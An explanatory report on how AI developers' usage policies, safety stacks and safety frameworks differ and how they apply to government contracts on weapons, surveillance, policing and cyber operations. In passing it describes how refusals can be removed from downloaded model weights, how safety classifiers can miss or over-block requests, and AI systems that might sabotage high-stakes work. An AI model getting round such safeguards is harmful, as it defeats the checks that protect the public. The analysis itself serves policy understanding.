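# How AI developers' usage and safety policies differ, and what becomes of them in government contracts

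## What is a usage policy, and what else limits how a government uses a model?

A usage policy, which some developers call an acceptable-use policy, is the set of rules an AI developer publishes on what its customers may and may not do with its models. The models are large language models, general-purpose programs that read and write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish one. Many of the rules concern misuse by private people, such as fraud or malware, but some directly affect government work in weapons, surveillance, policing and intelligence.

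Governments buy the same models. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. TechTarget's *The ethical implications of Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon* describes their dispute in early 2026 over Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Whether a private company's rules can limit such a customer depends partly on their wording, but also on the other controls around the policy and on how the agency obtained the model.

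### Five layers of control

Besides the usage policy, four things limit how a government uses a model: the law, any contract the agency negotiates, the technical safeguards around the model (the safety stack), and the developer's published plan for handling dangerous models (the safety framework).

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it, and how fast | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
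|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, presidents, departments, courts | Congress, usually over months or years; a president or a department, by signing a new order | The agency and the developer | Lawsuits, prosecutions, official investigations |
| Usage policy | The developer | The developer alone, often with about a month's notice | Customers whose contracts incorporate it | A warning, suspension or loss of access |
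| Negotiated contract | The supplier and the agency | Both sides together, within days if they agree | The parties that signed | Termination, or a legal claim |
| Safety stack | The developer's engineers | The developer, at any time, wherever it runs the model | Nobody in law; it acts on each request | A refusal or a blocked answer |
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer alone | The developer itself | No customer can breach it; a developer that does so risks mainly its reputation, unless a statute makes the plan enforceable |

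Some American legal limits on how the government uses a model are far easier to change than others. Changing the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, takes a constitutional amendment, while changing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs spying on communications inside the United States for foreign intelligence, takes an act of Congress. A president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which sets the ground rules for the intelligence agencies, without Congress. The Pentagon, itself a customer of AI developers, sets its own policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. These are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The law also has gaps. Government agencies can buy commercially available information, which is personal data that data brokers sell to anyone,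 such as the location records that phone apps collect. They can often do this without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company.

A usage policy binds customers through the contract they accept, not merely because the developer has posted it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly include the policy in the contract. Its *Commercial Terms*, for organizations, take effect as soon as a customer consents to them online or first uses the service. In 2025, Anthropic offered federal agencies slightly different terms through Carahsoft, a reseller of software to government. Those terms still required compliance with the usage policy, but held an agency only to federal law in its data-processing duties.

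Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or someone else's software. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, or throttle, suspend or end their access. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers can also lose access, and they can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

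A large customer, such as a government agency, can negotiate a contract with the developer that loosens the published policy or adds to it. Neither side can then change the contract alone, but together they can amend it quickly. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work on February 27, 2026. By March 2 the parties had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). According to the same post, OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms.

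OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so loosening those rules later would not widen what the Pentagon may do. If OpenAI is right, the contract fixes rules that the customer could otherwise change. But the published passages give a version date only for the weapons directive. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

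A developer's safety stack consists of the refusals trained into a model, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and monitoring. It acts on the request itself, before any legal review, and the developer can adjust it more or less at will. Under a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically but must notify the customer if an update materially reduces what they can do. OpenAI kept full discretion over the stack in its Pentagon deal. However, these filters can block permitted requests. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programs.

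The stack also works best where the developer can monitor and update the model. That is hard on a classified network, a government computer network for secret information, because most of a supplier's staff cannot see into it. OpenAI's answer in the Pentagon deal was to run the stack itself in the cloud and assign employees with security clearances.

A safety framework concerns the model more than the customer's conduct. It specifies the safeguards a developer must have in place for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people build biological weapons. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework can still affect a government customer indirectly, by determining which models the customer may have and with what protections.

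### One request through the five layers

Suppose an analyst at a US military command pastes a batch of intercepted messages into a model and asks it to summarize them.

Whether the law allows this depends on whose messages they are and how the government got them. Executive Order 12333 gives intelligence agencies wide latitude to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The government generally needs a court order under FISA to intercept an American's messages inside the United States for intelligence purposes. This example assumes that the messages are foreign and were lawfully intercepted.

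Anthropic's standard policy may still forbid the request. It bars customers from tracking a person without consent by monitoring communications. The ban also covers "analysis of previously collected data" and has no general exception for lawful interception. A summary that helps the analyst follow a particular individual would fall under this ban. OpenAI's policy instead prohibits intelligence work until OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

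A contract can remove either obstacle. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes agreements that let selected agencies carry out foreign intelligence analysis but keep the bans on domestic surveillance and weapons design. OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", subject to conditions, so the analyst at the command could probably go ahead. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which mainly intercepts communications, could not, even though the law would treat the two requests much alike. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new contract.

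The safety stack can block permitted uses and allow unlawful ones. If the people in the messages discuss nerve agents, a classifier may block a summary that the law and the contract both permit. If the messages came unlawfully from an American's phone, the model may still summarize them, because the text may not show whose phone it came from or whether a court approved the interception. This limits how well technical safeguards can enforce a rule about surveillance, since the rule depends on facts outside the request.

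A developer can also limit which models a government uses. As of March 2026, Anthropic confined its intelligence exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A signed exception would not entitle an analyst with a lawful purpose to use a more capable model that Anthropic had placed at a higher level. But the Responsible Scaling Policy would not stop an analyst from summarizing Americans' messages with a lower-level model, because safety frameworks are not meant to contain capabilities like summarizing text.

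### How a government gets a model

An agency can buy access to a model directly from the developer or rent it through a cloud provider, a company that runs computing for others in its data centers. It can also use the model inside another contractor's product, such as the data-analysis software that Palantir sells to military and intelligence agencies. The route matters because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it.

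In a direct purchase, the agency signs the developer's terms. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement is a direct purchase, and the company probably could not have secured a place for its own safety stack and cleared staff in the deployment without negotiating directly.

Cloud providers appeal to agencies because their systems may already meet government security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from 2024, announced that Claude was available in government marketplaces run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Early terms for Claude on Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, required Anthropic's customers to comply with AWS policies and their own AWS agreements, and Anthropic's usage policy also applies to them. Going through a cloud provider can also limit which models an agency can get. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with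 the Defense Department*, OpenAI planned to deploy only on cloud networks when it made its Pentagon deal. It had just announced a partnership with Amazon but was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

An agency that uses a model through a contractor's product may have no contract with the developer. The contractor has a contract with each, and the developer's limits reach the agency only if the contractor passes them on. Anthropic says its policy covers the end users of products that integrate Claude. But in practice, the developer's leverage is over the contractor, whose access it can cut off, and the developer may know little about what the end user is doing. TechTarget describes a case in which the Pentagon reportedly reached Claude through an integrated platform during the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, and Anthropic then had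 to ask how its systems were being deployed.

OpenAI's 2026 policy addresses part of this problem by requiring companies to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. A company that only builds the models into an application does not need that approval, but its customers' uses for national security and intelligence purposes still require separate approval.

Whatever the route, an agency may find that the terms do not suit its work. Andrew Borene, a former US intelligence officer, told TechTarget that agencies can then renegotiate, accept the supplier's constraints or switch suppliers.

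### How developers write and revise their policies

Company staff draft a usage policy without a customer vote, and the company publishes it with an effective date. Anthropic announced its 2025 revision on August 15, in *Usage Policy Update*, and the revision took effect on September 15. OpenAI posted its latest revision on October 21, 2026, effective November 20. Anthropic's latest is effective November 12, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*.

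The companies give broadly similar reasons for these changes. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) mentions the practical applications of the models, changing laws, and progress in both the models and the tools for catching misuse. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited new capabilities, kinds of misuse it had detected over the previous year, and a need for clearer examples of how the rules apply when Claude works autonomously as reasons for the 2026 revision.

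OpenAI keeps a public changelog with fourteen entries since February 2021, nine of them from 2021 and 2022. The entries record changes in how OpenAI enforces its policy as well as in the wording. OpenAI used to review customers' applications and make developers wait for approval. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait, and that November it dropped registration and turned to monitoring for violations. The 2026 revision provides for prior approval of a narrower group, including national security and law enforcement users.

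A developer can set different rules for selected customers. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the contract's limits and the safeguards adequate. It considers factors including the agency's legal powers, how far independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. The company's help page lists restrictions that still apply under such a deal, but the tailoring clause in the policy itself lists none, so much is left to Anthropic's judgment.

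OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, each limited to an approved partner, use and set of conditions. For national security work, it has a separate document, Principles for National Security Partnerships, in which it promises a set process for judging proposals. OpenAI compares the results to common law, with decisions building up into "case law" over time. Courts generally publish the decisions that later courts follow, but OpenAI promises to share its precedents "with the company", where legal and security obligations allow.

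A new policy does not necessarily replace an agreement already signed. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, "including any express permissions" in them. A government customer may therefore have permissions that do not appear in the policy on the developer's website, and the public cannot tell from reading that policy whether it does.

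## What do developers' published policies say about weapons, surveillance and cyber operations?

Usage policies vary considerably between developers. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman of Stanford compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules. His count covers only the written restrictions and doesn't measure how much misuse they prevent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since the study.

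Anthropic and OpenAI, which dealt with the Pentagon differently in early 2026, each publish one set of rules for all customers and another for governments they have approved. Both companies' current rules for all customers took effect in November 2026. Their rules for approved governments are older. Anthropic's help page on exceptions dates from March 2026, and OpenAI published its national security principles on July 8, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

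Both companies' standard rules would exclude most combat-related work. The companies differ more in what they still forbid after approving a government customer.

| Developer and customer | Weapons development | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Law enforcement | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all customers | Bans it, including software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | No separate rule; the weapons ban applies | Bans tracking a person without consent | Bans using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" | Bans hacking without the system owner's authorization |
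| Anthropic, selected governments | Keeps the ban on "design or use of weapons" | No separate rule; the weapons ban applies | May allow foreign intelligence analysis; keeps the ban on domestic surveillance | Keeps the standard rule | Keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, all customers | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No separate rule; the weapons ban applies | Bans monitoring or profiling with private data without authorization | Requires OpenAI's approval | Bans the "compromise, or breach of another's system" |
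| OpenAI, approved governments | No separate rule; OpenAI decides case by case | Bans them without "appropriate human judgment" | Bans "mass domestic surveillance" | Allows it if people make the high-stakes decisions | No separate rule; does not exclude offensive operations |

Silence in the table does not amount to permission, since a broader rule may still cover the use.

### Weapons

Anthropic bans customers from designing, producing, modifying or testing weapons. The ban also covers software and components for operating weapons, mounting weapons on drones or vehicles, and planning the deployment of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the 2026 revision of the policy explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones.

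OpenAI's usage policy has a one-line prohibition that covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The line appears in the October 2025 version, so it was already part of the standard policy when OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement in February 2026. Any work on weapons under that agreement would therefore have to be allowed by the negotiated terms or by an exception to the policy.

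The two weapons bans differ in borderline cases. Anthropic forbids customers to acquire or transfer weapons *illegally*, so a defense ministry could probably use Claude to compare bids for artillery shells without breaching the weapons rules. OpenAI's ban on "procurement" has no such qualification and would cover the same task. Anthropic's wording is clearer on borderline engineering work. It prohibits developing software "for the testing or operation of weapons", which includes code for a missile test rig, whereas OpenAI would have to decide whether a test rig counts as weapons development.

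Neither company's standard policy has a separate rule on autonomous weapons, and neither needs one, because a general ban applies whether or not a person approves each shot. Human approval becomes relevant when a developer permits some weapons work. In its principles, OpenAI refuses to support systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, the duration and the area, but does not require a person to approve every action.

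OpenAI's principles could allow some weapons that are autonomous by the usual definition. For example, a commander might launch a drone to destroy armored vehicles inside a marked area over the next two hours, and the drone would find and attack them without further human approval. Because the commander set the target type, the area and the time, OpenAI could approve the system after the "heightened scrutiny" it promises for systems that automate much of the targeting.

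OpenAI's red lines seem to forbid the same drone. When it announced its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and Broadband Breakfast reports that the company's July statement repeated this for its existing contracts. The two positions are compatible if the contracts are stricter than the principles, or if "direct" means steering the weapon but not helping to choose its targets. Under the second reading, the red line would not cover a large part of the targeting process.

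Anthropic also restricts unarmed machines. If Claude controls a drone in shared airspace and no person approves its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. An army flying supplies through radio jamming would presumably want the drone to keep flying. The requirements do not apply to waypoints that a qualified person reviews first, so the army could have Claude plan the route and a qualified officer check it before takeoff.

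### Surveillance

Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent applies to citizens and foreigners alike, however many people are tracked. Its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management", which usually means software that shows commanders where forces are and helps to direct them. An officer who uses Claude to follow enemy soldiers' movements is tracking people without their consent, so the surveillance rules exclude some ordinary military work even where no weapon is involved.

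Neither company's standard policy mentions commercially available information by name. Anthropic's rule still covers it, because the rule restricts how customers use data, including data that someone has already collected. Aggregated and anonymized analysis is allowed unless it serves a prohibited purpose. An agency could use Claude to count the phones that cross a border each day, but not to follow one phone to its owner's home.

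OpenAI's policy is more open to interpretation. It forbids customers to aggregate, monitor or profile people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". An agency might argue that location records that anyone can buy are no longer private, or that people authorized their use when they accepted an app's terms. OpenAI could reply that a record of someone's movements is sensitive however the agency got it.

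OpenAI also lists practices for which customers may "never" use its services, including building facial recognition databases without consent, identifying people remotely by their biometrics in public in real time, and predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Several of these bans closely follow the prohibited practices in the European Union's AI Act and share its limits. The ban on real-time identification probably would not cover running a face from last week's security footage through a recognition system. The ban on crime prediction probably would not cover a prediction that also draws on past convictions, since it may not rest "solely" on personal traits or profiling. OpenAI's broader privacy rule might still cover both.

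The word "never" may also be less absolute than it looks, because OpenAI reserves the right to grant partners exceptions to "certain restrictions." It does not say which restrictions it will not waive, so a government would have to ask.

OpenAI firmly prohibits mass domestic surveillance, even by governments it approves. Its definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" by a government of people within its jurisdiction. A program's size does not determine whether it meets this part of the definition, so a program that gathered the call records of every phone customer in a country could fall outside it if a court had authorized the program and limited how analysts searched the records.

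Other parts of the definition apply even if a statute permits the use. OpenAI will not support using AI domestically to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. The definition also protects foreigners inside the country. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* framed the company's demand in the Pentagon dispute as a limit on surveillance "of Americans".

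### Policing and other decisions about individuals

The companies disagree most clearly about police work. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make *or suggest* decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone. A suggestion breaks this rule even if a person makes the final decision. OpenAI requires law enforcement users to get its approval and then focuses on whether a person makes the decision.

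A detective might ask a model to rank twelve suspects in a burglary. Anthropic's policy forbids this, even if the detective treats the ranking as a rough guide. OpenAI could approve it, as long as the detective exercises real judgment and remains accountable. Both companies would probably let the detective's department use a model for legal research, though OpenAI would still have to approve the department first.

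OpenAI's approach depends on how good the human review is. The company acknowledges in its principles that reviewers may defer to a system's outputs or lack the time to assess them, and it promises to consider whether a system "enables real and appropriate human judgment". That test is sensible but hard to apply from outside a police department. Anthropic's ban avoids this difficulty, but it also rules out uses that pose fairly little danger, such as suggesting which cold cases deserve a second look.

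Outside law enforcement, Anthropic also relies on human review. It treats immigration and asylum status and public benefits as high-risk areas, where a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. An immigration agency that meets these conditions could have Claude recommend whether to grant asylum, but not whom to arrest. Anthropic waives human review for a few wholly favorable decisions, such as granting a public benefit in full, but not for granting asylum.

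In August 2025, Anthropic simplified the wording of its rules on police use and said that the change did not alter what it permitted or prohibited. Earlier versions contained exceptions for back-office tools and some analytical applications, which sometimes made it hard to tell what the company allowed.

### Cyber operations

Attackers and defenders use the same skills to look for flaws in software. Anthropic's policy distinguishes them mainly by whether the system's owner has agreed to the work. Customers may search for vulnerabilities in their own systems, in systems whose owner has authorized it, or within a bug bounty program, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. Without the owner's agreement, they may not break into a system, install hidden access tools or intercept communications.

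A lawful government operation can fail this test. Suppose a court authorizes investigators to enter a server that a ransomware gang controls. The gang has not agreed, so the operation falls outside Anthropic's exemption for authorized work. The rule against exploiting vulnerabilities specifies that authorization must come from the system owner, but investigators could argue that the court's order is enough under rules that do not mention the owner, such as the ban on bypassing security controls "without authorization".

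Anthropic's rules on infrastructure are also an obstacle to military operations. They ban interference with "the operation of military bases and related infrastructure", and the ban isn't limited to friendly ones. They also forbid disrupting power grids and telecommunications networks, which are common targets in war.

OpenAI's standard policy is shorter but similarly restrictive. It bans destroying, compromising or breaching another party's system. But for approved governments, OpenAI expressly declines to rule out "offensive and defensive military operations". It argues that people can describe the same operation as either, depending on its purpose and context. This argument is somewhat persuasive in cybersecurity, where an agency may enter an adversary's network to learn about a planned attack.

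Having given up the distinction, OpenAI must judge each operation against broad principles, and the public can do little to check the results. The partnerships it has publicized are defensive. Broadband Breakfast reports that the July statement listed cyber defense work with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

### Exceptions for governments

Under Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence analysis, an approved agency could follow a foreign official's movements and communications where the law permits it, which the standard policy's ban on tracking would otherwise prevent. Anthropic keeps its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. Because "all other use restrictions" remain, the ban on suggesting police decisions presumably does too.

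Two of these limits are hard to apply. Anthropic's help page does not define "malicious" cyber operations, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to call its own hacking malicious. The line between intelligence and weapons use is also unclear, because armed forces collect much of their intelligence to find targets. Identifying an enemy radar site from intercepted messages is foreign intelligence analysis, but running software that assigns a missile to the site is targeting, which the weapons ban covers. Anthropic could reasonably classify ranking fifty such sites by military value as either one.

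The exception is also much narrower than Anthropic's position with the Pentagon. Anthropic said it supported all lawful national security uses of AI except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, that position would permit lawful weapons design, weapons that keep a human in control, and smaller-scale domestic surveillance. The help page dated March 16, 2026 still rules out all three.

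The most likely explanation is that foreign intelligence analysis is only an example. The help page introduces it with "for example", and the policy's tailoring clause lets Anthropic decide on other changes. Someone who relied on the published documents would therefore have overestimated the limits Anthropic was prepared to insist on.

OpenAI makes fewer specific promises, and can grant a partner an exception even to its weapons or hacking ban. Only the prohibitions listed in its principles remain fixed for every government. They cover mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, uses that evade the law or official oversight, and facilitating war crimes and other gross violations of human rights.

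OpenAI gives more detail on which governments may qualify. It gives priority to the United States and its allies, but an alliance alone is not enough. The company also considers how democratic a government is, how well its laws protect individual rights, and the risks of the proposed deployment. If a partner persistently departs from the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

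These rules also matter to the contractors through which many agencies get a model. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that a company that builds Claude into a product may be exposed to the behavior of its own users, and advises such companies to check that their terms of use cover this. *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that users of an application may lose access to Claude because the application's developer broke the rules. An agency could therefore lose a tool because of a contractor's violation.

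### How the policies changed from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and early 2025, three large developers relaxed published restrictions on military work. The first was OpenAI, whose policy had listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses, next to weapons development. A revision on January 10, 2024 removed that phrase but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. The policy no longer barred a military office from getting help with summarizing training manuals, for example.

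In its changelog, OpenAI said only that it had made its policies "clearer" and added "more service-specific guidance". After The Intercept reported the deletion, OpenAI explained that some national security uses fit its mission, such as its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the remaining language was vague and left unclear how OpenAI would enforce it.

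OpenAI has since introduced a different restriction, requiring prior approval for national security use. OpenAI says its approach has evolved because AI capabilities, available safeguards and global threats have changed.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had released its Llama models for anyone to download, under terms that prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 it kept the prohibition but exempted US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that it was in America's security and economic interests for American open models to become the world standard.

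A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta replied that its terms did not allow this. The episode gave critics of the arrangement grounds to object that Meta could permit its own government to use Llama but could not stop a rival military from using it without permission.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The pledges were part of the AI Principles it adopted in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage.

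Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning its red lines and saw the decision as evidence that voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

Google changed its pledges about what it would build itself, while OpenAI and Meta changed their rules for customers. The most important change in Google's position on weapons therefore did not appear in its terms of service.

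Later revisions have gone in different directions. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 describes prohibited weapons work in more detail, but Business Today reports that it also drops a blanket ban on personalized voter targeting. OpenAI's revision of the same month added the approval requirement for law enforcement. The companies' stated reasons are not independent evidence of their motives, so they don't establish whether competition led to the earlier relaxations.

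### Why licences on downloadable models are harder to enforce

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud provider's, and customers send requests to the model there. Others publish the weights, and anyone who downloads these "open-weight" models can run them on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta did with Llama, but has few ways to enforce it.

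The developer of a hosted model can screen each request, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this, because requests no longer pass through its systems. It also cannot take the copy back. The user can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

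A developer therefore usually learns of a violation from outside, if at all. The Chinese work with Llama became known because the researchers had described it in published papers. If they had kept it secret, Meta would probably never have known. OpenAI has criticized other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, where it thinks technical safeguards are also needed. It was defending its own Pentagon agreement at the time, but the criticism applies most strongly to open weights, because the developer has no working safeguards of its own after the download.

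If a developer discovers a violation, its main remedy is to sue for breach of the licence or copyright infringement. Suing is of little use against a foreign army and of limited use against the US government. Federal law generally restricts a copyright owner to claiming money in the Court of Federal Claims, so the owner cannot get an order that makes an agency stop.

Many open-weight models come with no restrictions on use. Mistral, a French developer, has released several models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit what people use the software for. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the same licence in August 2025. A weapons manufacturer can run gpt-oss on its own machines without the exception it would need to do the same work on OpenAI's hosted services.

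Leaving a use unmentioned also has a different effect in these licences. When a hosted service's usage policy does not mention a use, the developer may still object under a broader rule or withdraw access. Apache 2.0 grants everyone a permanent right to use the software on a few conditions, mostly about notices and attribution. None of those conditions concerns weapons, surveillance or hacking, so the licence permits all three, subject only to the law.

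## How do developers' safety frameworks differ, and who gets their most capable cyber models?

A developer uses a safety framework to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and with what protections. The framework therefore applies before customers have the model, unlike a licence or a usage policy. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have also adopted frameworks.

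All five follow roughly the same procedure. The developer names a capability that could cause catastrophic harm, sets a threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and applies safeguards to any model that reaches it. In 2026 OpenAI took a model through every step for cyber capability.

### How a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

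The framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

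OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold. It can then order deeper testing, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit dangerous behavior from the model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users often find better ways to work with a model after its release.

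A High model must have adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule lets OpenAI resume development before implementing those safeguards, but a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks of development.

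On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this finding to stronger monitoring and containment during training. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model that week.

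OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It was rewriting the document in August, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version in late October. OpenAI therefore seems to have settled what a Critical model needs around the time it was deciding whether to release one.

A model rated Critical can still be released to the public. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the threshold, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers, with the protections it had built for Astra. The public's safety depends on how well those protections work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 framework, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI promises to choose a measure and a passing level for each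 safeguard, but only case by case, so outsiders cannot know beforehand what would count as failure.

### How the five frameworks compare

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds, none of them for cyber capability. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, and one concerns automated research. So when Anthropic restricts a model because of its hacking ability, it does so by choice.

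Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* all address cyberattacks. Developers revise these documents often. The table describes Google's version from September 2025, xAI's from August 2025 and Meta's from February 2025.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required for heavily redacted reports on models past the automated-research threshold |
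| OpenAI | High and Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |
| Google | One level, for substantial help with high-impact attacks | An internal governance body | At Google's discretion |
| xAI | No capability level; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | xAI, with staff assigned to particular risks | At xAI's discretion |
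| Meta | Attack scenarios, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network | Senior leaders | At Meta's discretion |

xAI's test differs most from the others, because it measures how a model behaves with its safeguards on. A model that could break into a power company would pass if it reliably refused to. That is useful to know about a public chatbot, but it says little about a version supplied to a customer who has negotiated fewer refusals.

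Each company makes the final decision about its own models. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each risk assessment and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. It says the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that advises leadership, "may" review the conclusions.

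Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. It may redact parts where needed, for example because of national security restrictions or contracts with third parties, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and records its progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons filters, completed in October. OpenAI publishes test results and the reasoning behind its decision for each major release, and describes the safeguards for models above the High threshold.

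Anthropic has the firmest commitment to outside review, but it applies only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has passed the automated-research threshold. On November 10, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. Anthropic could hold both positions, in which case no released model would trigger the duty. The trust can still request a review on its own initiative.

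Anthropic has also voluntarily invited outside reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data and interviewed staff for a report published in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepting that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that evaluators with employee-like access had since begun work at the company.

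### Models for governments and classified networks

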